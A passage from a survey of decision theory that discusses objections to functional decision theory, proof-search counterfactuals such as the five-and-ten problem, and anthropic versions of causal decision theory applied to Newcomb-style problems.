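He has three worries about that supposition. One is that in mathematics, people accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B is derivable from A, as they do in proofs by contradiction. But everything is derivable from a mathematical falsehood. So if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million, and any other claim would follow too.

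Second, the agent's revised credences may not be probabilities. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while she supposes the false output. But those axioms entail that the algorithm has a different output, and a probability function that assigns probability 1 to some premises must also assign probability 1 to whatever they entail. Joyce's theorem assumes coherent probabilities, so Schwarz doubts that FDT can use it.

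His remaining worry is about which other outputs stay fixed. Suppose FDT outputs B in one problem and B′ in another. If it had output A in the first, would it still have output B′ in the second? If not, the agent might choose an act in the first problem because of the advantages of a different act in the second.

The examples in the FDT paper differ on whether changing the output for one input also changes the output for others. With transparent boxes, the agent changes her output for a full box and keeps her output for an empty one. But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe someone who hates the gym and would gain $1,000,000 in utility from getting fit, which takes a few dozen visits. She reasons that if she goes this week she will go next week too, because the two decisions don't differ in any relevant way. Her observations in the two weeks will differ at least in the date, so she is letting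 outputs for different inputs change together. Both treatments are sensible, but the theory needs a rule for which differences are relevant, and the paper doesn't give one.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek answers the first two worries well. He points out that philosophers already have several accounts on which supposing a mathematical falsehood does not make every conclusion follow. Some add impossible worlds to Lewis's similarity ordering, and others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. Kocurek's own account treats the supposition as a change in how the agent interprets her words. To suppose that her function outputs "both boxes", she considers an interpretation on which that sentence is true and checks what else is true on that interpretation.

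To keep her credences coherent, he separates the logical words the agent uses from those the theorist uses to describe her. For example, an intuitionist logician doesn't accept that every sentence is either true or has a true negation, so she may be less than certain of "A or not A" in her own sense of "not". The theorist can still divide the possibilities she considers into those where A holds and the rest, and her credences in these two groups add up to 1. Similarly, an agent can suppose what she would call a contradiction while her credences obey the probability axioms as the theorist states them.

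The worry about other outputs remains. Kocurek says that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which, but he admits that this isn't a complete theory. He also suggests that artificial agents could learn whichever similarity orderings or graphs give them the most utility across typical cases. That would provide a procedure for choosing, but someone would still have to decide how to count the utility. An agent scored only on the runs in which she sees a full box will learn a graph on which she takes both boxes, while an agent scored on every run will learn one on which she leaves the $1,000.

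### Procreation and the $1 blackmail

Kocurek also argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function I use, whose outputs could not have been different, or it can mean whichever function I use, which might have been a different one, just as the tallest person in the room might have been someone else. On the second reading, "if my algorithm had output two boxes" describes a possible situation in which I use another algorithm. This reading is enough unless the agent is certain that she would use the same function whatever it output. Few humans know their own algorithm, though a program that can read its source code might. Schwarz had asked for something similar, and could not see why the agent shouldn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A.

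Schwarz's Procreation case shows why it matters which reading the theorist picks. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make his life miserable, though he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none. So FDT recommends that he have children and be miserable.

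Suppose a childless life is worth 15 to him, a life with children 10 and never existing 0, and let r be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same output. Assume that he was born anyway if his father's choice didn't depend on it. Having children then has an expected value of 10 and remaining childless 15(1 − r), so he has children if r is more than a third.

On Kocurek's second reading, the man supposes that he himself uses another algorithm. If nothing links his father's algorithm to his, his father still has a child, and the man can remain childless and enjoy his 15. That answer is more attractive, but the theorist then has to explain why a twin's algorithm would change with the agent's when the father's doesn't change with the son's. The reading avoids impossible suppositions but, like Taylor's proposal about source code, leaves open what varies with what.

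A commenter on Schwarz's post tried to show that the original case is inconsistent. If the man's father had children only because his own father would otherwise have had none, and the same was true of each earlier ancestor, then the first ancestor in the line had no such reason and would have stayed childless. Schwarz replied that he had meant the father's choice to be only probable evidence. This answer works because the first ancestor may have followed another theory or wrongly believed that his father followed FDT.

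Schwarz also imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since not being blackmailed is no longer an option. The user dxu answered on LessWrong that the victim can't assume she is real, because she may be a hypothetical version of herself whose behaviour the blackmailer is considering, and her decision settles which she is. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. If dxu means that the blackmailer might be running a conscious simulation, the victim would have a reason to doubt that she is real, but that doubt would come from her beliefs about where she is and would not need counterpossibles.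 If dxu means only that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, Schwarz already agrees, and says that it doesn't bear on what to do now.

FDT's advice here depends on the costs and on how often the blackmailer errs. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, payment costs $1,000 and the threatened disclosure costs $1,000,000. An agent disposed to pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. An agent disposed to refuse receives it only when the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay, so refusing is better if the chance of that error is below 0.1%.

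### Whether two machines run the same algorithm

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, raises a problem that would remain even with a perfect theory of counterpossibles. His example compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" abroad, the foreign machine computes the sum and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves determines which it is. If so, nothing determines whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm, or therefore whether FDT recommends one box or two.

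The usual reply is that the two calculators match once we relabel their outputs, and that FDT needs only this sort of match. This works for the calculators, but with enough freedom to relabel, we could match almost any complicated process to almost any algorithm. MacAskill imagines that part of the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm, so that the economy would also have been different if she had chosen differently. FDT needs some limit on relabelling to rule this out.

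A "pragmatic" version of FDT from 2026 supplies a limit and avoids counterpossibles. The agent first works out which act CDT recommends and its expected utility. She then looks for processes whose outputs match her own choices after relabelling, and tests each match as a programmer might test whether two programs do the same job. For each match, she finds the act that would be best if the other process's output changed with her choice, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. She does this act if it beats the CDT act, and otherwise follows CDT. She takes one box if the predictor simulated her, and both if the predictor went only by her nationality.

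This is much closer to a usable procedure, but it doesn't settle how to value the CDT act. Suppose the agent expects to take one box, and so thinks box B is 99% likely to be full. Under CDT, taking both boxes is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $991,000. One-boxing is worth $990,000 if the prediction varies with her choice, so she reverts to CDT and takes both. If she instead assumes that the predictor would have foreseen a CDT choice, taking both is worth $11,000 and she takes one box. The procedure has to specify the second calculation to give the intended answer.

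Acting on a match only when it benefits the agent is also suspicious. In Procreation, the man knows that he exists, so CDT values remaining childless at 15. Moving together with his father offers him at most 10, so he ignores the match and has no children. Most people will like that verdict, but he reaches it by disregarding a dependence because taking it into account would leave him worse off. If the dependence is real and relevant to choice, that is no reason to disregard it.

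MacAskill also argues that FDT takes both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor who knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both can beat chance without representing anyone's algorithm. If such predictors don't count, he says, FDT has lost its original motivation. He also finds it arbitrary that a physical process should start to matter once someone looks at it and fills the box accordingly. Several commenters were happy to take both boxes when the predictor relies on nationality, which is reasonable, because an English agent who takes one box doesn't become Scottish. Demski took the objection more seriously, writing that he treats such challenges as "extra requirements for the behavior of logical counterfactuals" rather than as objections to the whole project.

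### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent chooses between two open boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100 and is safe. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent can see a bomb in Left, and the predictor wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. If the agent takes Left, the agent will burn slowly to death. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no one will ever predict her choices again.

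FDT recommends Left. If her function output "Left" in this situation, the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would have been no bomb. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars, the output "Left" has an expected cost of D divided by a trillion trillion, and the output "Right" costs $100. She therefore takes Left unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion.

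MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each act will bring her should take the act that brings the most. Defenders of FDT reply that the same principle forbids paying in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a traveller dying in the desert only if the driver believes the traveller's promise to pay $1,000 in town. Once in town, the traveller is certain that paying will only cost her money, yet many people think she should pay. MacAskill can accept this parallel, since he holds that becoming someone who pays is rational even though paying is irrational. Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay and the other agent should avoid the bomb has a harder task, because the judgment that the traveller should pay may rest largely on moral gratitude to the driver.

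Demski compares the agent who burns to a gambler who took excellent odds and lost. The gambler has no grounds to call the bet foolish. But a gambler bets before she knows the result, whereas the agent sees the bomb while she can still take Right. The comparison helps only if the agent ought to choose by the odds she had before looking, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Another commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb in Left, the prediction depends on what the algorithm outputs when Left is empty. Its output when a bomb is visible then matters only if the predictor has made a mistake, so FDT recommends Right. If she saw the bomb and the note, FDT recommends Left. FDT therefore gives a definite answer once this detail is specified.

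### Tuned, unfinished or wrong

Bomb is therefore poor evidence that FDT can justify any choice. If its defenders could pick counterpossibles freely, they would surely have picked some that kept the agent away from the bomb. They accept Left because the theory commits them to it. Schwarz likewise objects that FDT gives a clear but crazy verdict about the $1 blackmail. Critics and defenders disagree there about whether to judge an act by the situation the agent can see or by her prospects before she saw it, and a better account of counterpossibles would not settle that disagreement.

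Procreation and the calculators show instead that the theory is unfinished. FDT determines the best output once it has a graph, but the paper gives no general method for drawing one. This hardly matters in the standard problems, because their descriptions specify that the predictor models the agent and that the lesion does not. In cases specified less fully, a theorist could draw whichever arrows gave her favourite answer. Demski's "extra requirements" come close to this, since he would use his preferred verdicts to shape counterfactuals that nobody has yet defined. Developing a theory that way is legitimate, as Kment's example showed earlier, but the verdicts that shaped it can't then count as evidence for it.

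Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote, where voting costs each voter $1,000. Under CDT, each should stay at home unless she already expects the other nine to vote. If all ten are known to follow FDT, each votes, because the same function decides for everyone. Real voters are a harder case because they reason only partly alike. Let s be the probability that the other nine would vote if one voter's algorithm output "vote", and assume that otherwise they would stay at home. Voting is then worth 1,000,000s − 1,000, so she should vote if s is above 0.1%. A theorist can reach either answer by saying that people are, or are not, similar enough for s to exceed that threshold. Surveys could establish how often people like her vote, but that is a correlation, and applying FDT requires knowing how much of it would persist if her algorithm gave a different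 output.

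## Counterfactuals defined by proof search

FDT needs a graph of what depends on the agent's output, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, two contributors to LessWrong, proposed a way to do without the graph. The theorist writes the situation as a computer program, World, which outputs the agent's payoff. World contains the agent's program, Agent, and the agent knows the code of both. To learn what would happen if it took action a, the agent looks for a number u and a mathematical proof that if Agent outputs a, World outputs u.

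This leaves the theorist few choices. "If" has its meaning from elementary logic, where "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The proofs come from a fixed formal system, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The theorist doesn't have to decide which possible worlds are most similar to the actual one or where the arrows go in a causal graph. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) adds that the theorist doesn't have to locate the agent's copies either, because a proof about World's output must already account for every place where Agent runs.

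### Newcomb's problem as a program

The simplest version of the agent works in three steps:

1. For each available act a, search for a proof in PA of a sentence of the form "if Agent outputs a, World outputs u".
2. Record the first u found for each act.
3. Output the act with the highest recorded u.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, applies a slightly longer version of this to Newcomb's problem. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) The predictor runs Agent and puts the million in box B if the output is "one box". World then runs Agent again to get the actual choice, and pays out. Both runs must give the same output, so one can prove from World's code, without knowing how Agent works, that the payoff is 1,000,000 if Agent outputs "one box" and 1,000 if it outputs "both". An agent that finds these two proofs takes one box.

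A search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end, so Slepnev gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a sentence has a proof. No real computer could run this agent. Soares and Fallenstein excuse this because they want a definition of the best act, not a practical program.

The agent can also search for proofs about policies. Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent that does this refuses to pay in the retro blackmail problem, whereas a system using updateless CDT pays. If the agent outputs "refuse", the copy that the researcher examines does too, so he never releases the virus.

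In counterfactual mugging, the answer depends on how the theorist writes World. If World plays out both results of the coin toss and outputs the average payoff, the agent can prove that paying yields 4,950 and refusing yields 0, so it pays. If World starts after the coin has landed tails, paying yields −100 and the agent keeps its money. So the theorist still needs a reason to use the probabilities from before the toss.

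### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose the agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and World outputs the value of the note it takes. No predictor is involved, and there are easy proofs that the $5 note yields 5 and the $10 note yields 10. But the agent may take the $5, because it may first find a proof that taking the $10 yields 0.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) sets out the argument, which relies on Löb's theorem. For any sentence S, if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA proves S. So PA proves this conditional only for sentences that it also proves, which is surprising because we trust PA and might expect it to prove the conditional for every S. Someone trying to prove S in PA may therefore assume that S is provable.

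Let S be "Agent takes the $5".

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Then it is also provable that Agent does not take the $10, since it takes only one note.
3. In elementary logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever follows. So "if Agent takes the $10, World outputs 0" is provable too.
4. Suppose the agent's search reaches that proof before the honest one. It records 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, and takes the $5.
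5. So if S is provable, S is true. PA can prove this by following the code.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent therefore takes the $5. A proof like the one in step 3 is called a *spurious proof*, although it contains no error. Its conclusion is true because the agent acted on it and did not take the $10. Schwarz objected to FDT that in mathematics everything follows from a false supposition, and that problem is why the agent gets $5 here instead of $10.

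Step 4 requires PA to prove facts about the order in which the agent searches. The step can't work for every order, since the same argument with the notes exchanged would then prove that the agent takes the $10. In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent tries the possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. His theorem implies that, ties aside, the agent takes the $5 whenever the first payoff it tries for the $10 is below both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5. With the same two notes, an agent that starts with 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5 takes the $5, while one that starts with 10 for each takes the $10.

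Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how much control the designer of a proof search can have over an agent's choice. The agent accepts any valid proof that some act is best. A malicious program looks for a proof that taking the $5 note yields 5 and that doing anything else yields at most 5. If it finds one, it passes the proof to the agent, which takes the $5 and so makes the claim true. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. Slepnev concludes that valid mathematics can make an agent choose arbitrary acts, which is close to the objection that counterfactuals can be tuned to any answer.

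It can also happen by accident. Suppose World does a long calculation before paying out the $10. The genuine proof must include that calculation, while the spurious one can ignore it. An agent that begins with the acts likely to have short proofs may find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation instead ended in a payoff of 0, the agent might correctly take the $5 because of the same spurious proof. A correct choice is therefore weak evidence that the agent's counterfactuals are correct.

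### Doing what one proves one will not do

Nesov's repair adds a step before the search. If PA proves that Agent will not output a, Agent outputs a immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem PA proved that taking one box yields 42. PA also proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The new rule would then make the agent take one box, and PA would have proved something false. If everything PA proves is true, this can't happen, so the only payoff the agent can prove for each act is the one that follows from World's code, and the agent never has to apply the rule.

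Benson-Tilsen gives a more general reason for the rule, which otherwise looks like a trick to remove the bad answer. He considers simple worlds in which the payoff depends only on the act, and proves that a search order guarantees the best act only if the first payoff tried for every act is at least as high as any possible payoff. This has much the same effect as Nesov's rule, since an act that the agent provably won't do gets the top score. With any other order, the agent will never do the act whose first payoff is lowest, however much it really pays, if some other act pays more than that first payoff.

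This result covers every simple world, including the one with the two notes. But we can tell which act is best in those worlds only because we already know what each act would lead to. So the theorem gives a reason to adopt the rule if we want the agent to choose well by counterfactuals we already accept, but it doesn't explain why those counterfactuals are correct. Benson-Tilsen remarks that in such worlds the agent could work out what other programs would get from World in its place. He keeps the harder method because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

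He is also uneasy about the rule because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and it's unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities, because a rule of doing any act that has probability zero may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal.

### Searching for the best outcome first

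Soares and Fallenstein avoid the extra rule by fixing the order of search. Their agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some act leads to each one, and does the first act for which it finds a proof. In a twin's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, it finds no proof that either act yields 3. It then proves that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

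Spurious proofs don't mislead this agent about itself. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't do a, PA would also prove that a leads to the best outcome. The agent would find that proof while it was still considering the best outcome, and would either do a, which contradicts what PA proved, or do another act that really leads to the best outcome. So the order in which the agent considers outcomes has the same effect as Nesov's rule. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a forum post on how well such agents perform, reports that the same result should hold for both versions.

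This repair seems less contrived, because an agent that wants the best outcome has an ordinary reason to look for it first. But if the conditionals accurately described what each act would bring, an agent could try the payoffs from worst to best and still choose correctly. Such an agent can end up with the $5, depending on how it breaks ties, so the order of search is making up for a fault in the definition.

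The fault reappears when the agent evaluates a different program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "low", in a world where "high" yields 3, "medium" yields 2 and "low" yields 1. PA proves that this program never outputs "medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "medium", the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks "medium" before "high", it selects "medium" as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a simple program, or a rock with "Low" written on it, counts as an agent. But we can say what each output would yield in World whether or not we call the program an agent, and "medium" would yield 2.

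### Short proofs and slight doubts

A commenter on Slepnev's first post suggested ignoring a conditional if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove its "if" part. This rule has a good independent motive, since we learn nothing from such a proof about the connection between the act and the payoff. Slepnev replied that he could recreate the same problem by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

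Others hope that real agents are too uncertain about themselves for the problem to arise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, criticise models that separate an agent from its environment, and an agent that is part of its environment can't be sure that its hardware works. But in an essay for MIRI, a research institute, they point out that an agent who is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still run into the usual trouble when it reasons about that case. Another commenter proposed giving the agent a small chance of being replaced by a random program, so that no act is impossible. Slepnev answered that the agent's copies would then have to randomise together, which isn't realistic in a prisoner's dilemma. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats random exploration in learning agents as the counterpart of Nesov's rule, and Troll Bridge, a later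 problem for such agents, relies on similar reasoning.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant made the idea about proof length more precise. He conjectured, roughly, that if "if P, then Q" has a proof and "if P, then not Q" has either no proof or only a much longer one, then Q would be true if P were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which act 1 pays $10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and nothing if it isn't, while act 2 pays $5. The agent takes act 1 if PA proves that act 1 yields $10, and otherwise takes act 2. PA is presumably consistent, so it seems that act 1 would pay $10.

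But suppose the agent takes act 1. Its search must have found a proof that act 1 yields $10. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so PA proves that the agent takes act 1, and therefore that World pays $10. World pays $10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. Gödel showed that only an inconsistent system can do this, so PA is inconsistent and World pays nothing. PA can reproduce this argument, so it proves that act 1 yields nothing. It doesn't prove that act 1 yields $10, so the agent settles for $5.

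Nesov's rule doesn't help here. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take act 1, it would also prove that act 1 yields $10, and the agent would already take act 1 for that reason. The fault is in the proof's inference from the act back to its cause, the successful search, and from there to the consistency of arithmetic. This resembles the second onlooker's claim that Fred would have jumped only if there had been a net below. In a causal graph, intervening on the act would cut the arrow from the search to the act. The conclusion drawn from the counterexample is that logic has no good equivalent of that cut yet.

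### Refutation and repair

People disagree about Newcomb's problem and Bomb, but nobody thinks the agent should take the $5 in the five-and-ten problem. That problem therefore refutes the unrepaired proposal, because Slepnev and Nesov defined the proposal so precisely that once someone has written down World, the formal system and the order of search, nobody can reinterpret "would" to avoid the result.

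The repaired theory also gives some unwelcome verdicts. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. It does, and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse. A defender can reply that $1 is the most anyone can get against a 9, but must accept that the theory recommends writing 1.

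The charge of ad hoc repair is stronger. Nesov's rule is general, and Benson-Tilsen's theorem supports it as a rule for choosing in simple worlds. But it is ad hoc as an account of what would happen, because it keeps the faulty definition and only stops the agent from proving the conditionals that expose the fault. Those conditionals return when the agent evaluates a program that always outputs "low". Correcting the definition would require specifying which logical facts stay fixed when a program's output changes, and FDT's graph lacks that information.

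## Keeping ordinary counterfactuals and changing beliefs about where one is

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent, a causal theorist may not need to revise any counterfactuals. In a detailed enough simulation, the simulated agent sees the same two boxes and thinks the same thoughts as the real one, so the agent can't tell which of the two she is. If she is in the simulation, box B is still empty, and taking only box B causes the predictor to fill it. "Would" keeps its orthodox causal meaning. The only change is to the agent's self-locating beliefs, which are her beliefs about which person, copy or moment she is.

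### Choosing inside the prediction

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the statistician Radford Neal suggested versions of this argument in 2005 and 2006. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the calculation for a perfect predictor and an agent who thinks it 50% likely that she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box brings the real agent $1,000,000 more, whatever the real agent then does. If she is the real agent, taking one box loses her $1,000. So one-boxing is ahead by

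0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

and it stays ahead as long as her credence in being the simulation is above about 0.1%.

This argument assumes that the simulated agent wants the real agent to have the money. If she wanted money only for herself, she would gain nothing by filling a box for someone else, and the argument would fail.

In functional decision theory, the agent treats her act and the prediction as varying together. If she instead keeps ordinary counterfactuals and is unsure where she is, she affects either the prediction or the real choice, and she doesn't know which.

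The same doubt can produce updateless choice. With transparent boxes, the predictor has to simulate the agent looking at a full box B, so seeing a million no longer proves it is there. Demski makes this point in the forum post *CDT=EDT=UDT*. If the predictor is perfect and the agent expects to leave the $1,000, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If she is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 gains $999,000, because the real agent gets $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 she would get if box B were empty. If she is the real agent, leaving it loses $1,000. On average, leaving it gains $499,000. An agent who expects to take both boxes has an even stronger reason to leave the $1,000, because no real agent with that policy ever sees a full box, so she must be the simulation.

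In counterfactual mugging, suppose that Omega runs a simulation of you being asked for $100 whenever the coin lands heads. You then face the request once whichever way the coin lands, so the request is no evidence of tails. Paying is worth $4,950, the same as before the toss. Earlier, getting this answer required two changes, to what the agent supposes and to her probability for heads. Now she supposes an ordinary act, and her doubt about where she is restores the probability of heads. (The simulated Omega does have to tell her falsely that the coin landed tails, which fits badly with Nesov's stipulation that Omega is honest.)

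### Halfers, thirders and the self-indication assumption

A credence of one half seems natural when there is one real agent and one simulation. It is harder to know what to believe when the number of copies depends on chance. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who tosses a coin. On heads she decides at random whether to fill box B, and on tails she simulates the agent and predicts correctly, so she is right 75% of the time.

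This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

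The *self-indication assumption*, which generalises the thirder's answer, is that an agent's credence in being at a position should be proportional to the expected number of agents at that position who have her evidence. An agent facing the 75% predictor could be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails. The expected number of agents at each position is 1/2, so she gives each a credence of 1/3. A halfer instead gives the simulation 1/4, half the probability of tails.

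A thirder and a halfer who follow CDT both take one box if box B might contain $1 million. But suppose box B holds either $2,500 or nothing. Before the prediction, a policy of taking one box is worth 0.75 × 2,500 = $1,875, and a policy of taking both is worth 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625. The thirder compares a gain from taking one box of 2,500/3, about $833, with a loss of two thirds of $1,000, about $667, and takes one box. The halfer compares a gain of $625 with a loss of $750 and takes both.

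This is an instance of a theorem in Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015). (*De se* beliefs are self-locating beliefs.) Conitzer calls a game additive if the agent's acts don't change how often she wakes or what she knows on waking, and if each act's effect on her total payoff doesn't depend on her other acts. In additive games, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her expected payoff as judged beforehand, and a halfer sometimes doesn't. The thirder does so because she weights each awakening by the probability of the coin result that leads to it, and the expected total payoff is a sum over awakenings with those same weights.

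Conitzer warns against concluding that thirders have the correct beliefs, using a game in which Beauty wakes three times and each time presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she does so once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times. She assumes that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is Left, pressing Right now raises her payoff from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right now raises her payoff from nothing to $100. So she always presses Right and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have paid $200.

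Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With 99% probability the game is as before, and otherwise she gets $100 each time she presses Left. A follower of CDT with correct beliefs still always presses Right and expects $99. Someone who swapped the two probabilities would always press Left and expect $201. Her belief about the coin is still wrong, even though it pays better. So a theorist who defends self-locating beliefs by the policies they produce needs another reason to think the beliefs are true.

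### The absent-minded driver

Beauty's three selves fail to coordinate because the value of each act depends on the others. The same thing happens in the absent-minded driver problem, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver reaches intersection X, where she can exit or continue. If she continues, she reaches intersection Y, where she has the same choice. The intersections look identical, and at Y she won't remember passing X.

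In a comment on Demski's post, Wei Dai proposed a variant in which exiting at X pays 1, exiting at Y pays 0 and continuing past both pays 2. Obviously she should always continue. Let p be the probability with which she continues at an intersection. Before she sets out, her expected payoff is

(1 − p) · 1 + p(1 − p) · 0 + p² · 2 = 1 − p + 2p²

On the road, she uses the self-indication assumption. She always reaches X and reaches Y with probability p, so her credence in being at X is 1/(1 + p) and in being at Y is p/(1 + p). At X, exiting pays 1 and continuing pays 2p, because she will continue again with probability p. At Y, exiting pays 0 and continuing pays 2. Continuing now is therefore better by

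[(2p − 1) + 2p] / (1 + p) = (4p − 1) / (1 + p)

A policy is *ratifiable*, or stable, if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it.

| Probability of continuing | Payoff expected beforehand | Advantage of continuing now | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | 0 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |

A driver who expects always to exit is certain that she is at X. If she continued just this once, she would exit at Y and get nothing, so she exits. Wei Dai thinks this is obviously crazy. Continuing with probability 1/4 is the worst available policy, but it is also stable because it leaves her indifferent between exiting and continuing.

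In 2016 Jessica Taylor proved a general result about such problems. In a memoryless environment, an agent moves through a series of states. At each state she makes an observation and chooses an act on the basis of that observation alone. Taylor showed that every ex ante optimal policy is stable for an agent who follows CDT and the self-indication assumption. To see why, suppose the agent shifts a small probability ε from act b to act a whenever she makes a certain observation. Her expected utility beforehand changes by about

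ε · Σ N(s) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

where the sum runs over the states s in which she makes that observation. N(s) is the expected number of times she visits s, and Q(s, a) is the expected utility of doing a there and following her policy afterwards. The self-indication assumption makes her credence in s proportional to N(s), so CDT prefers a to b exactly when this sum is positive. If it were positive for an act b that her policy uses, she could improve the policy by shifting some probability to a, so the policy wasn't optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved much the same thing in 1997.

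The driver case is a counterexample to the converse. Demski's post originally described CDT with the self-indication assumption as equivalent to a form of updateless choice, but Demski corrected this after Wei Dai's comment.

### Predictors who simulate nobody

Taylor's result covers problems in which everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of her. Cooper and colleagues ask whether it extends to other predictors and to twins who merely think alike. They call anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a *dependant*. A dependence function F gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have.

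Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug that stops her remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 units of utility, and Theodora's cooperation gains her 3. In one version, if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

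F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, each time she woke, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. So Dorothea gives credence 6/7 to being in a simulation, and uses ordinary causal reasoning about what her act would cause there.

Three policies are stable for her: never cooperating, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. They are worth about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 to her beforehand, so both the best and the worst possible policies are stable.

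A fixed simulation model like this exists only for some dependence functions, so Cooper and colleagues also develop three other approaches.

| Approach | Condition on the dependence functions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation model for the whole problem | Polynomials that can be written without negative coefficients | Every ex ante optimal policy is stable |
| A series of ever closer simulation models | Continuous | Some series of stable policies converges on the ex ante optimal ones |
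| A different simulation model for each policy the agent might expect to follow | Differentiable | Every ex ante optimal policy is stable |
| Generalised Generalised Thirding | Differentiable | Every ex ante optimal policy is stable |

Except in the approach with a series of models, the theorems also identify all the stable policies. A policy is stable if a small shift from it towards any act would not begin to raise ex ante expected utility. A minimum can pass this test as well as a maximum, because the slope can be zero at both. So the claim that the stable policies "include" the ex ante optimal ones means only that an agent who already expects to follow the best policy has no reason to abandon it. An agent who starts with other expectations may never arrive at that policy. This hardly matters in the standard Newcomb problem, where expected utility rises linearly with the probability of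 taking one box, so only one-boxing is stable.

Suppose that in Bomb the simulated agent also sees a bomb in Left. An agent who expects to take Left is almost certain that she is the simulation, since a real agent with her policy would almost never see a bomb, so she takes Left. But an agent who expects to take Right thinks it 50% likely that she is real. Taking Left would then give her an even chance of burning to death and an even chance of saving the real agent $100, so she takes Right. Both policies are therefore stable, one for each side in the dispute over Bomb.

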